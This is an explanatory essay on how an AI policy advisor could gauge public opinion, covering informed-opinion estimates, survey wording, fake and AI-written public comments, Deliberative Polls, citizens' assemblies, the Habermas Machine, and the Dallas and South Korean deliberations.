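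Caplan's method works only if the economists were right. They had good evidence on some of the questions, but they were less clearly right about trade. In the 2010s, economists found that Chinese imports had hurt some American towns far more, and for longer, than most of the profession had expected. A gap between experts and the public may also come from different values, which his adjustments for ideology would only partly account for.

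### Experiments and estimates

Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster tested for one systematic mistake without relying on experts. In their laboratory experiment, people played a prisoner's dilemma for money and voted on whether to change its rules. Such a game might give two players nine points each if both cooperate and five each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other gets three. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both tend to end up with five. A tax of one point on cooperation and four on defection lowers every payoff, but it makes cooperating the better choice, so two sensible players get eight each.

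Slightly more than half of the participants voted against a change like this. They saw the tax but underestimated how much it would alter other people's behaviour. When the vote was on removing such a tax, many made the opposite mistake and supported a change that would leave them worse off. The researchers found evidence that the mistaken beliefs caused the votes. A congestion charge has the same structure, because drivers see the fee more easily than the emptier road.

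Nearly half of the participants voted for the tax, even though the experiment had no newspapers, parties or experts to explain it. But an advisor could help to correct the mistake that the experiment found, by showing people how others would respond before asking what they want. Their answers would then no longer be stated preferences in the strict sense.

Other researchers have tried to calculate what better-informed people would say without informing anyone. They use a survey that measures each person's political knowledge and opinions. They estimate how opinions vary with knowledge among people of the same age, sex, income, education and so on, then predict what each person would say with the highest level of knowledge. If well-informed pensioners support a tariff less than poorly informed ones do, the model predicts that support among pensioners would fall if they were all well informed.

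Larry Bartels used a model to estimate how fully informed voters would have voted in the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. The typical voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed from the model's estimate by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. In a 1998 article, Scott Althaus compared actual opinion on 45 policy questions with simulated informed opinion. The two often differed by several points, enough to reverse some narrow majorities.

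These numbers show that errors don't always cancel, but only if knowledge causes the differences. It may not, because people who follow politics closely may also differ from their neighbours in curiosity, upbringing or the company they keep, and the survey won't have measured all of that. Bartels relied on interviewers' impressions of how well informed people were, and Althaus on factual quizzes, but someone who can name the chief justice may know nothing about housing policy. Parties would also offer different policies to an electorate that knew much more.

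An AI policy advisor could produce estimates like these for any survey that includes a few knowledge questions. It should label them as guesses based on a model, because no member of the public has expressed the opinions they describe.

### Wording and lobbying

The wording of a question can change the answer even when people have genuine opinions. In the 1980s the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, asked some people whether the country spent too little on "welfare" and others whether it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Around a quarter said yes for welfare, compared with nearly two-thirds for assistance to the poor. It is hard to call either answer a mistake, since "welfare" makes people think of particular programmes and recipients. But a minister who wants to cut benefits and one who wants to raise them can each commission an honest poll that seems to support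 their position. An advisor that writes survey questions should therefore test several wordings and report all the results.

Organised groups have more to gain from such choices than ordinary people do. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a levy costs 20 million households £3 each and gives ten companies £6 million each, so that the total gain equals the total loss. Few households will spend an afternoon fighting a £3 charge, and any that does will share the benefit with millions that did nothing. A company with £6 million at stake will hire a lobbyist. If the government then holds an open consultation, it will hear mostly from people who had a reason to organise or whom somebody else organised.

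### Fake and machine-written comments

The largest documented fraud of this kind took place before language models could write passable letters. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake. A broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). Its contractors copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data stolen in a breach. A 19-year-old in California sent more than 7.7 million comments against repeal.

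The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but internal documents showed that the campaign was meant to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. An advisor that only counted the comments for and against repeal would mainly have compared comments from an industry campaign with comments from one teenager.

Until recently, people could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov, the US government's website for comments on proposed rules, without inventing any comments. The site asked anyone who attached a file how many other people it represented, and added the number they entered to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this in July 2026 on a land management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to more than a million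 by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September. An advisor would have made the same error if it had taken the headline figure as a measure of public feeling instead of reading the comments.

The effect of language models is harder to establish. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality regulator voted 7–5 against a plan to use fees and sales targets to phase out gas heaters and furnaces. Its board had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The regulator's staff contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three of those said they hadn't written.

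Five replies out of 175 are weak evidence about 20,000 emails, and the regulator didn't conclude that AI had written them. The headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* is stronger than the article's evidence supports. The article notes that almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, by the campaign consultant's count, and that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Still, agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, on a plan that staff expected to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Even if every sender was genuine, the emails were not a fair sample of the region, because the campaign solicited them from more than half a million people in its own database.

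Officials elsewhere have similar suspicions. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes public bodies receiving floods of apparently fake comments against renewable energy. In the widest survey so far, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), Schmitz, Hammond and Chan found 84 surges in demand on government services, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outlets had attributed to AI. The cases include comments on environmental assessments in Germany, local plans in Britain and energy strategy in Japan. In 87% of the cases, people used language models to generate text and almost always did the rest of the work by hand.

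Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how much of the growth AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. They also found that most of the people involved were acting in good faith. A claimant who asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a clear objection is still submitting her own comment. Officials in Japan and Germany dismissed some consultation responses in batches, which risks discarding comments like hers along with fake ones. A California bill introduced in February 2026 would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback, and a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require guidance for federal agencies on managing electronic comments. For either purpose, officials need to know whether a real person stands behind a comment rather than whether AI wrote it, since people have long been able to submit their views in letters written by someone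 else.

The simplest defence is to stop treating consultations as polls. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), written by two former federal officials who read public comments, notes that US agencies have no duty to consider how many comments they receive, and that the arguments matter more in law. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that AI tools group comments by the issues they raise and flag near-duplicates from a single source, and that agencies disclose any weights they use and record how they dealt with each substantive objection. Flagging duplicates will get harder because CiviClick and its competitors sell letters that all read differently, but an official who has already answered an objection loses little when a campaign sends it another 20,000 times.

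An advisor can measure how many people hold an opinion with a random-sample survey, in which the researcher chooses whom to ask. A campaign can't get into the sample by sending more letters, but it can still try to change what the people in the sample think. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes a fictional European referendum in 2029 in which AI-generated neighbours, soldiers and worried mothers argue for mass deportations across thousands of online forums, and the measure passes with 58% of the vote. Everyone who votes in it is real, so the scenario shows the limit of any defence based on checking identities.

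## The case for following what people conclude after deliberation

Deliberative democrats think an opinion gets its authority from the reasons behind it, so they respond to uninformed answers, slanted questions and organised campaigns by changing how people form opinions before anyone counts them. A whole country can't deliberate together, so they would ask a smaller group, called a mini-public, to do it instead. An advisor who took this approach would recommend what the group concluded.

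### Why reasons should count

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as participants in a discussion. This revises Kant's test, in which a person asks herself whether she could want everyone to follow the same rule. Habermas (1998) objected that Kant's test relies on her imagining everyone else's situation, which works only where people lead fairly similar lives. Otherwise, each person has to test the rule from her own point of view, and that takes a real conversation. The same objection applies to an official or a language model that tries to work out alone what disabled claimants could accept.

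Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, based an account of democracy on the related idea that citizens justify the terms of their association "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens" (quoted in Peter, *Deliberative democracy*). On this account, a company that wants a subsidy has to give a reason that the people paying for it could accept, rather than just report that it wants one.

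In a passage in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen argues that discussion needs free expression and association, and that gross inequalities of power undermine it. For example, firms that can cheaply move their investment abroad have little reason to accept the result of a discussion about labour standards. An assembly about social media would have the same difficulty if the platforms could credibly threaten to leave the country.

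James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, saw deliberation as a remedy for rational ignorance, because one person at a table of 15, in a sample of a few hundred, has much more reason to study a policy than one voter among millions. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, adds that choosing people by lot can improve the discussion. A lottery brings in a wider range of experience than elections, which tend to favour people who are confident, well connected and well educated. She argues that groups whose members think differently often solve problems better than groups of abler people who think alike. Part of her case rests on a mathematical theorem whose assumptions critics consider too strong for politics.

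A lottery also keeps the group roughly representative without anyone deciding who speaks for whom. If a tenth of the population rents from a council, a random sample of 100 will include fewer than five council tenants only about 2% of the time. But a sample that size will usually miss very small minorities. Gypsies and Irish Travellers make up about one in a thousand people in England and Wales, so a sample of 100 would include none of them about 90% of the time. If the question were whether to close a Traveller site, the organisers would have to invite Travellers separately, at least as witnesses.

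### How a Deliberative Poll works

A Deliberative Poll surveys the same people before and after a period of discussion, usually a weekend. If the British government held one on under-16s and social media, a survey organisation would draw a random sample of the public and ask them what they thought of a full ban, a narrower law against addictive features, and no new law. It would then invite them to meet, and normally pay their costs so that carers and people on low wages could come.

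Before the meeting, the organisers send participants a briefing with the arguments for and against each option. People who disagree about the policy vet the briefing for accuracy and balance, and the organisers publish it so that outsiders can object. At the meeting, the organisers assign participants to small groups at random. A trained moderator in each group stops a few people from doing all the talking and checks that the main arguments come up, but doesn't push for agreement.

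Each group also decides what to ask the experts. In plenary sessions, experts and politicians who disagree with each other answer the questions. A psychologist who thinks social media harms teenagers might sit beside one who thinks the evidence is weak. At the end, every participant fills in the original questionnaire again, in private.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports more than 150 Deliberative Polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions since Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. Each poll records participants' individual opinions before and after discussion, with no group verdict, and participants may end up further apart than they began. Some organisers also survey a control group that doesn't attend, which helps them distinguish the effect of the discussion from that of news during the same period.

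### How a citizens' assembly differs

A citizens' assembly meets for longer and votes on joint recommendations. Climate Assembly UK, commissioned by six House of Commons committees in 2019 and held in 2020, recruited its members in the usual way. The organisers sent letters to 30,000 households, and 1,748 people volunteered. A computer then picked 110 of them who together resembled the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, region and level of concern about climate change. Fewer than 6% of the letters produced a volunteer, so the members could still have differed from the public in ways the organisers didn't measure, such as willingness to attend long meetings.

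The members then spend several weekends learning from experts and campaigners, discussing what they learn, and drafting recommendations with help from facilitators. Finally, they vote on the recommendations, usually by secret ballot.

Because assembly members draft their own proposals, their final vote can measure support for a compromise rather than for their first choices. Suppose that after three weekends, 45 members of a 100-person assembly favour the social media ban, 40 the narrower law and 15 no new law. A Deliberative Poll would report that split. The assembly keeps working, and a member proposes banning under-13s and switching off addictive features for everyone aged 13 to 15, which passes with 82 votes.

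The result is valuable to an advisor because it identifies a policy that nobody had listed and that people with different starting points can accept. But the advisor would be wrong to report that 82% of an informed public wants this policy. The members wrote the text to win over the people in that room, and another assembly might have found a different compromise. Some may have voted for it because they had spent weeks with the people who drafted it. To estimate public support, the advisor would have to ask a new sample about the finished text.

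The order of the votes matters too. In 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly considered the clause in the constitution that banned nearly all abortions, and 87% of members voted against keeping it in full. In a second vote, 56% chose to amend or replace the clause rather than delete it. In a third, 57% chose a replacement that would explicitly let parliament make the law on abortion. The final recommendation therefore depended on a sequence of votes, two of them fairly close, and someone had to choose that sequence. Whoever sets the agenda has power in an assembly as well, although the members can see it and object.

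### What would entitle an advisor to use the result

The advisor's reason for listening to a few hundred people is that their conclusions are supposed to show what millions of others would think if they deliberated too. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the changes in participants' opinions show what the public would conclude if people had the chance to become more informed and engaged. The Lab describes *America in One Room*, a national Deliberative Poll on electoral reform, as a way to find out what Americans would think "under good conditions".

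Nobody can directly check a prediction of what the whole public would conclude after deliberation, because the whole public will never deliberate, but an advisor can look for indirect evidence. Before deliberating, the people who attended should have given similar answers to those who declined, and both sides of the debate should accept the briefing as fair. A second sample that goes through the same process should reach similar conclusions. The sample must also be large enough, since the margin of error on a percentage is about seven points either way with 200 people and a little over four with 500. Without this evidence, the advisor knows only what a group of well-briefed volunteers thinks.

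Even a correct prediction may not give the group any authority. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, Lafont argues that self-rule requires the governed to decide for themselves what benefits them, so good laws made on their behalf aren't enough. She later applied this argument to mini-publics. Participants' views resemble the public's when they arrive, but if deliberation changes their minds, their views no longer do. Everyone else would then have to obey conclusions they don't share and haven't heard the arguments for.

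Lafont's objection is strong against letting mini-publics make law but much weaker against letting an advisor cite them, because a minister who reads that informed citizens turned against age checks, and why, still has to persuade parliament and the voters. Citing mini-publics also fits Habermas's view of democracy better than letting them make the final decision. In the two-level model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces through his work, people raise problems and test arguments in informal public debate, and formal institutions turn the results into decisions. The advisor should therefore report a mini-public's reasons along with its conclusion, and say how far the conclusion is from current public opinion.

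### Mongolia's law

Mongolia has gone furthest in giving Deliberative Polls an official role. In December 2015, 317 residents of the capital, Ulaanbaatar, spent two days comparing 14 possible infrastructure projects. The city put all 14 into its plan in the order the participants finally ranked them, with better heating for schools first. In February 2017, parliament passed a law requiring a Deliberative Poll on any proposed constitutional amendment before parliament can consider it.

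The law addresses several ways organisers could bias a result. An advisory committee of eight neutral members, drawn from research, business and non-profit groups, writes the questionnaire and picks the experts. A professional survey organisation must select the participants, and the law sets standards for sample size and turnout.

The first poll under the law took place in April 2017. Mongolia's National Statistical Office selected 1,568 households, and 1,515 people completed the first interview. The organisers invited 785 of them, and 669 came to the Government Palace for two days to discuss six proposals that the committee had drawn from thousands of public meetings. Support fell most for adding a second chamber of parliament and for choosing the president indirectly instead of by popular vote. Parliament dropped both ideas and passed a set of amendments in November 2019.

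The governing Mongolian People's Party had favoured indirect election, and it held 65 of the 76 seats in parliament, more than the three-quarters needed for an amendment. The party gave up a change it had the votes to pass, which suggests that the poll had some influence, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the poll ended those proposals. The law leaves the decision with parliament, so deliberation has roughly the role that an AI policy advisor could give it.

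### The Habermas Machine

Weekends like these are expensive, and few governments will hold one for each of the hundreds of questions they consult on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could do part of the work. Google DeepMind's system, the Habermas Machine, collects each side's views privately, as a mediator would, and then proposes a text that all of them might accept.

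A group usually had five members. Each spent five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method. It ran this simulated election several times and showed the winning statements to the members, who ranked them. The members then wrote private criticisms of the top statement. The system drafted and ranked new versions that took the criticisms into account, and the members voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

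The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, made one member of each the mediator, and paid that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were trained amateurs, so this is weak evidence of how the machine would do against a professional. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

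The criticism round helped. People preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the experiment. They might have preferred it only because they saw it last, so the researchers had another 50 groups compare revisions that used the criticisms with statements written without them. The groups ranked the ones that used the criticisms higher.

Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement within groups by subtracting the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other. A group that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points after mediation, as if one person in a group of five had joined the majority on every fifth question. When other groups only read and rated each other's opinions, their scores didn't change. The researchers found a similar effect in rounds that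 the human mediators won, so the convergence may have come from private mediation in general and not from AI.

Finally, they ran what they called a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to resemble the British population discussed nine issues in three one-hour sessions. The groups again became less divided, and on five of the issues opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. But the assembly had no experts or fact-finding phase, and the machine can't check facts. The researchers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. An advisor shouldn't treat such a statement as a deliberative outcome, because the people who endorsed it never received balanced information.

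### Agreement as the goal

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine misapplies Habermas's theory. Habermas thought that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to win. He didn't think a good discussion has to end in agreement, and late in life he called consensus "unattainable". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from the scholar Volpe. The machine searches for the text people are most likely to endorse, so it has no good way to determine that a group's positions are irreconcilable.

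Its designers replied in the original paper that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Some of them later added that the machine could write that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would set the agenda for the next discussion. They also concede that in large groups, trying to win endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

Five people who disagree about how much freedom a 14-year-old should have may all endorse a sentence saying that safety and freedom both matter. A minister can't act on that sentence, and would learn more from an accurate account of where the five disagree. The designers have shown that the machine could write such an account, but not that its scoring system would favour that account over the bland sentence.

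*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the voting rule, the Schulze method, readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. If three people slightly prefer statement A to statement B, and the other two can't accept A at all, A wins, although all five could have lived with B. The paper proposes rules that guarantee minorities a way to avoid the statements they most oppose. In the British experiments, minorities averaged 29% of a group and the revised statements gave their views a weight of about 36%, so the machine didn't generally ignore them, though it could still have ignored the minority in a particular group. The title of a letter by Spang and Coeckelbergh, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, states a further objection, which a rule based only on equal votes and rankings can't meet.

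### Contact between participants

People who use the Habermas Machine write alone, read a statement and write alone again, without ever talking to each other. Palomo Hernández objects that nobody has to defend a view to anyone who rejects it, and that the machine takes people's preferences as given when deliberation is supposed to help form them. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra says the process shouldn't count as deliberation. He also notes that the study didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect people on the other side.

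The designers accept that something may be lost, but argue that writing in private protects people from social pressure. They add that participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt pushed towards a view. They leave open whether trust between participants is necessary for producing a good proposal or getting people to accept it. They also ask critics to consider all the people affected by a policy who are never included in an in-person event.

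An advisor that only has to determine what people would conclude doesn't need friendships between them, but it can't so easily do without their exchange of arguments, which gives the conclusion its authority. Tessler and colleagues didn't compare their machine with groups that talked, so their results can't show how much that exchange would have changed the outcome.

### Trust in the machine

Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a concern about this in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they worried that people may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, without understanding that its designers had chosen how to rank statements and tune the models. If so, some of the endorsement the study measured was for the author's supposed neutrality. Researchers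 could test this by giving groups identical statements and telling only some groups that a person wrote them.

The designers later proposed showing participants how the system expects them to rank each statement and letting them correct the predicted ranking. This would expose mistakes about individuals, but people could correct every prediction and still not realise that the voting rule favours majorities. The designers have also worried about the opposite danger, that people will reject good statements because a machine wrote them.

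AI summaries of a deliberation get harder to check as more people take part. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that these summaries tend to smooth over disagreement, and that neither participants nor organisers can easily tell when they do. Landemore nevertheless sees AI as a way to bring far more people into deliberation, for example through many mini-publics with rotating members. The machine's designers suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but a concern shared by 50 of the 1,000 would average one supporter for every two tables, so it could disappear in the first round even if every table treated it fairly.

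AI can also help people deliberate without writing their conclusions for them. Stanford's online platform for Deliberative Polls uses an automated moderator to manage small-group video discussions, and participants have rated these about as highly as discussions with human moderators. Participants still argue with each other directly and answer the final questionnaire themselves.

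## Whether deliberation improves judgment or only changes it

People who take part in Deliberative Polls and citizens' assemblies often change their minds, but this doesn't show that their new opinions are better, since advertising can change minds too. Researchers can't check opinions on most policy questions against a known correct answer, so they look for indirect signs of improvement, such as whether participants know more afterwards and whether they changed their minds because of the arguments or the influence of the group.

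### America in One Room

The best-documented American test of deliberation took place in Dallas in September 2019. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy over a long weekend, and 523 of them completed the event. A control group of 844 people answered nearly the same questionnaire over the same period but didn't attend the event or see the briefing. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

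*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on the 26 proposals that most divided the parties. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other. By the end of the weekend, the parties' average ratings had moved closer together on 22 of the 26. On 20, the change was significant compared with the control group, which hardly moved. The table gives some of the average ratings.

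| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

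Both parties became more supportive of the trade agreement and less supportive of the savings bond, rather than simply moving to the middle. Support for the bond among Democrats fell from 62% to 21%. Democrats worried about the cost of some of the economic proposals. Overall, participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so it is hard to argue that the organisers tilted the whole event towards one party, though a single session could still have been one-sided.

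People who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement was bound to happen, because a person at 10 can only stay there or go down, and people who give an extreme answer one week often give a milder one later for no particular reason. But both effects also applied to the control group, and these participants still moved significantly more on every proposal. Members of each party also rated the other party about 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale, relative to the control group.

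The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among participants than in the control group, and participants began slightly further to the left. Comparing each group with its own starting point accounts for the difference in starting views, but not for the possibility that people who will give up a weekend to talk politics with strangers are also more willing to change their minds.

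### How long the changes lasted

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months later. It averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average fell from 4.14 to 3.87 over the weekend, then rose to 4.05. On immigration it fell from 4.34 to 3.17, then rose to 4.01. Measured against the control group, the effect on policy opinions seems to have disappeared by July 2020.

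Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter much for public consultation, which is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. They are right if the participants only forgot the arguments, since a juror who can't remember the evidence a year later may still have reached the right verdict. But if the participants went home and heard good objections that hadn't come up that weekend, their first conclusion was less considered than it looked. The surveys don't show which of these happened. An advisor should at least give the date of any deliberative outcome it cites and say what has happened since.

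Voting intentions differed more, with 59.5% of participants planning to vote for Joe Biden in October 2020, compared with 44.6% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", because participants were following the campaign more closely and had learned more about politics. The raw difference probably overstates the effect, because participants had started out further left. The researchers estimated that about two percentage points of the effect came through changes of opinion during the weekend, but none of these findings shows that participants voted more wisely.

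### Knowledge and single-peaked preferences

Participants learn from deliberation. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) covers nine Deliberative Polls. In those where factual knowledge could be measured, the share of questions that participants answered correctly rose by an average of 22 percentage points. In a later South Korean deliberation on nuclear waste, correct answers to a question on energy imports rose from 48.2% to 68.5%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal*. These gains show that participants absorbed the organisers' material, which is an improvement only if that material was fair.

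List and colleagues also tested whether deliberation brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked on a shared scale, which would rule out majorities that go in circles. Few large groups meet the condition perfectly, so the researchers measured how close each group came:

S = m / n

Here n is the number of participants, and m is the largest number whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same scale. In the earlier example of a social media ban, a narrower law and no new law, the scale with the narrower law in the middle fitted the first two blocs, which made up 68% of voters. No other scale fitted more voters, so S was 0.68, close to the minimum of two-thirds for three options with no ties. If 18 of the 32 voters in the third bloc moved the narrower law to second place, S would rise to 0.86 and the cycle would disappear.

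Across 13 issues, S rose by an average of 0.10. It rose by 0.14 on issues that few people had thought about, such as how Texas utilities should generate electricity. On three well-known issues, including the future of the British monarchy, it didn't rise on average. The increase was 0.15 among participants who finished the weekend knowing more and 0.05 among those who finished knowing less. People came to share a clearer idea of what they disagreed about, but agreement about the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues.

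This is some of the best evidence that deliberation improves preferences as well as changing them, because it makes the majority's choice depend less on who sets the agenda. But the average benefit was zero on controversial issues, where governments are most likely to want help, although preferences on those issues were already fairly well ordered. Comparing people by how much they learned is also weaker evidence than an experiment, since those who learn a lot in a weekend may differ from others in many ways.

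A shared scale can also have drawbacks. Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that agreeing on one demands far more of people than it seems to, and leaves little room for pluralism. If an assembly comes to see social media law as a choice between safety and freedom, a member who cares mainly about the platforms' political power may have no sensible position on that scale.

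### South Korea's reactors

In 2017 South Korea used a Deliberative Poll to decide whether to finish building Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two nuclear reactors that President Moon Jae-in had pledged during his campaign to scrap. The project was already 28.8% complete and had cost about $1.4 billion, and his decision to stop work caused an outcry. Moon let a panel of citizens decide and promised to accept its answer, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2017) reported. The company building the reactors expected a three-month halt to cost it $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

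According to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, a nine-member committee then surveyed about 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. It selected 500 of them at random, after sorting them by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. On 16 September, 478 came to an orientation, and 471 stayed until the final vote.

The participants spent the next month studying. They received a 70-page book with a chapter by each side, with the order reversed in half the copies. Nuclear experts checked the numbers in the chapters, but nobody reviewed the other arguments. Each side also recorded five video lectures. From 13 to 15 October, the participants met in the city of Cheonan for four sessions. Each session included presentations from both sides, an hour of discussion in groups of nine or ten, and questions to the two sides.

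The committee surveyed people in the initial poll, at the orientation, and at the start and end of the Cheonan meeting. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which used the poll to test language models posing as citizens, gives the results for participants who chose a side. Support for resuming construction was 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% after the study period and 59.2% after the final session.

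These percentages leave out undecided participants, whose share changed the most. In the committee's published results, about 36% were undecided at first, 25% on arrival in Cheonan and 3% at the end. As a share of all participants, support for finishing the reactors therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for scrapping them from 28% to 39%. The undecided divided in much the same way as the people who already had an opinion.

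When the committee asked for a final choice, 59.5% chose to finish the reactors and 40.5% to scrap them. A stable power supply was a main reason, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. The committee's chair said that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). But 53.2% wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run, while 35.5% wanted to keep relying on it.

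Moon accepted both conclusions. On 22 October he announced that construction would resume and that the government would allow no new reactors after these two. In 2022 his successor dropped the ban on new reactors.

Moon's government paid for the process and followed a recommendation it hadn't wanted. This is better evidence of a fair process than a result that pleases the organisers, especially since critics had complained that stopping work on the reactors in advance would push participants towards scrapping them. Deliberation doesn't always move participants towards nuclear power. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean poll with one the Japanese government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster, in which support for abolishing nuclear power increased significantly.

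### What discussion adds to information

In Korea, the balance between the two sides moved by 2.3 percentage points during the study period and by almost nothing during the three days in Cheonan. Discussion may have helped undecided people make up their minds, but the approaching deadline could have had the same effect. Many participants complained that an hour of discussion was too little for nine or ten people who also had to agree on questions for the two sides. The meeting also mixed discussion with presentations. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018), a paper by two nuclear researchers, argues that the last presentation swayed some of the final survey answers.

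Other evidence suggests that discussion matters more than this. Fishkin and colleagues cite two earlier projects that separated the parts of a Deliberative Poll. In both, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. One of these projects, held in New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002, covered the local airport and the sharing of property taxes between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first, so midway through, each group could serve as a control for the other. List and colleagues report that most of the movement towards single-peaked preferences came from the event itself, and little from reading beforehand.

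Chatbot conversations provide another comparison, because they supply arguments without other citizens. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), three-quarters of the 4,088 American participants discussed policy proposals with a language model for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to one about travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy conversations tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as earlier Deliberative Polls had. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 0.3 points on a 10-point scale, while the chatbot conversations didn't narrow it.

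Perhaps arguments are enough to move the average, but opponents need to meet before they move towards each other. The experiment doesn't prove this, because ten minutes is also much shorter than a weekend. If it is true, an advisor that gets its "informed opinion" from individual briefings will tend to overstate how divided an informed public would be.

### Group polarisation and unequal influence

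The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes groups more extreme, an effect known as group polarisation. If most members of a group start out on the same side, most of the arguments they hear will support that side. Members who want the others' approval will then move further in that direction. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie assembled ten small groups in Colorado, some from liberal Boulder and others from conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the liberal groups had become more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and opinion varied less within each group.

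A Deliberative Poll's random groups, trained moderators and private questionnaires should prevent this, and the results from Dallas suggest that they do. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, even groups of like-minded people didn't polarise when they had balanced information and a trained moderator. Sunstein's warning applies fully to public meetings and online forums, so an advisor shouldn't treat them as sources of deliberative outcomes.

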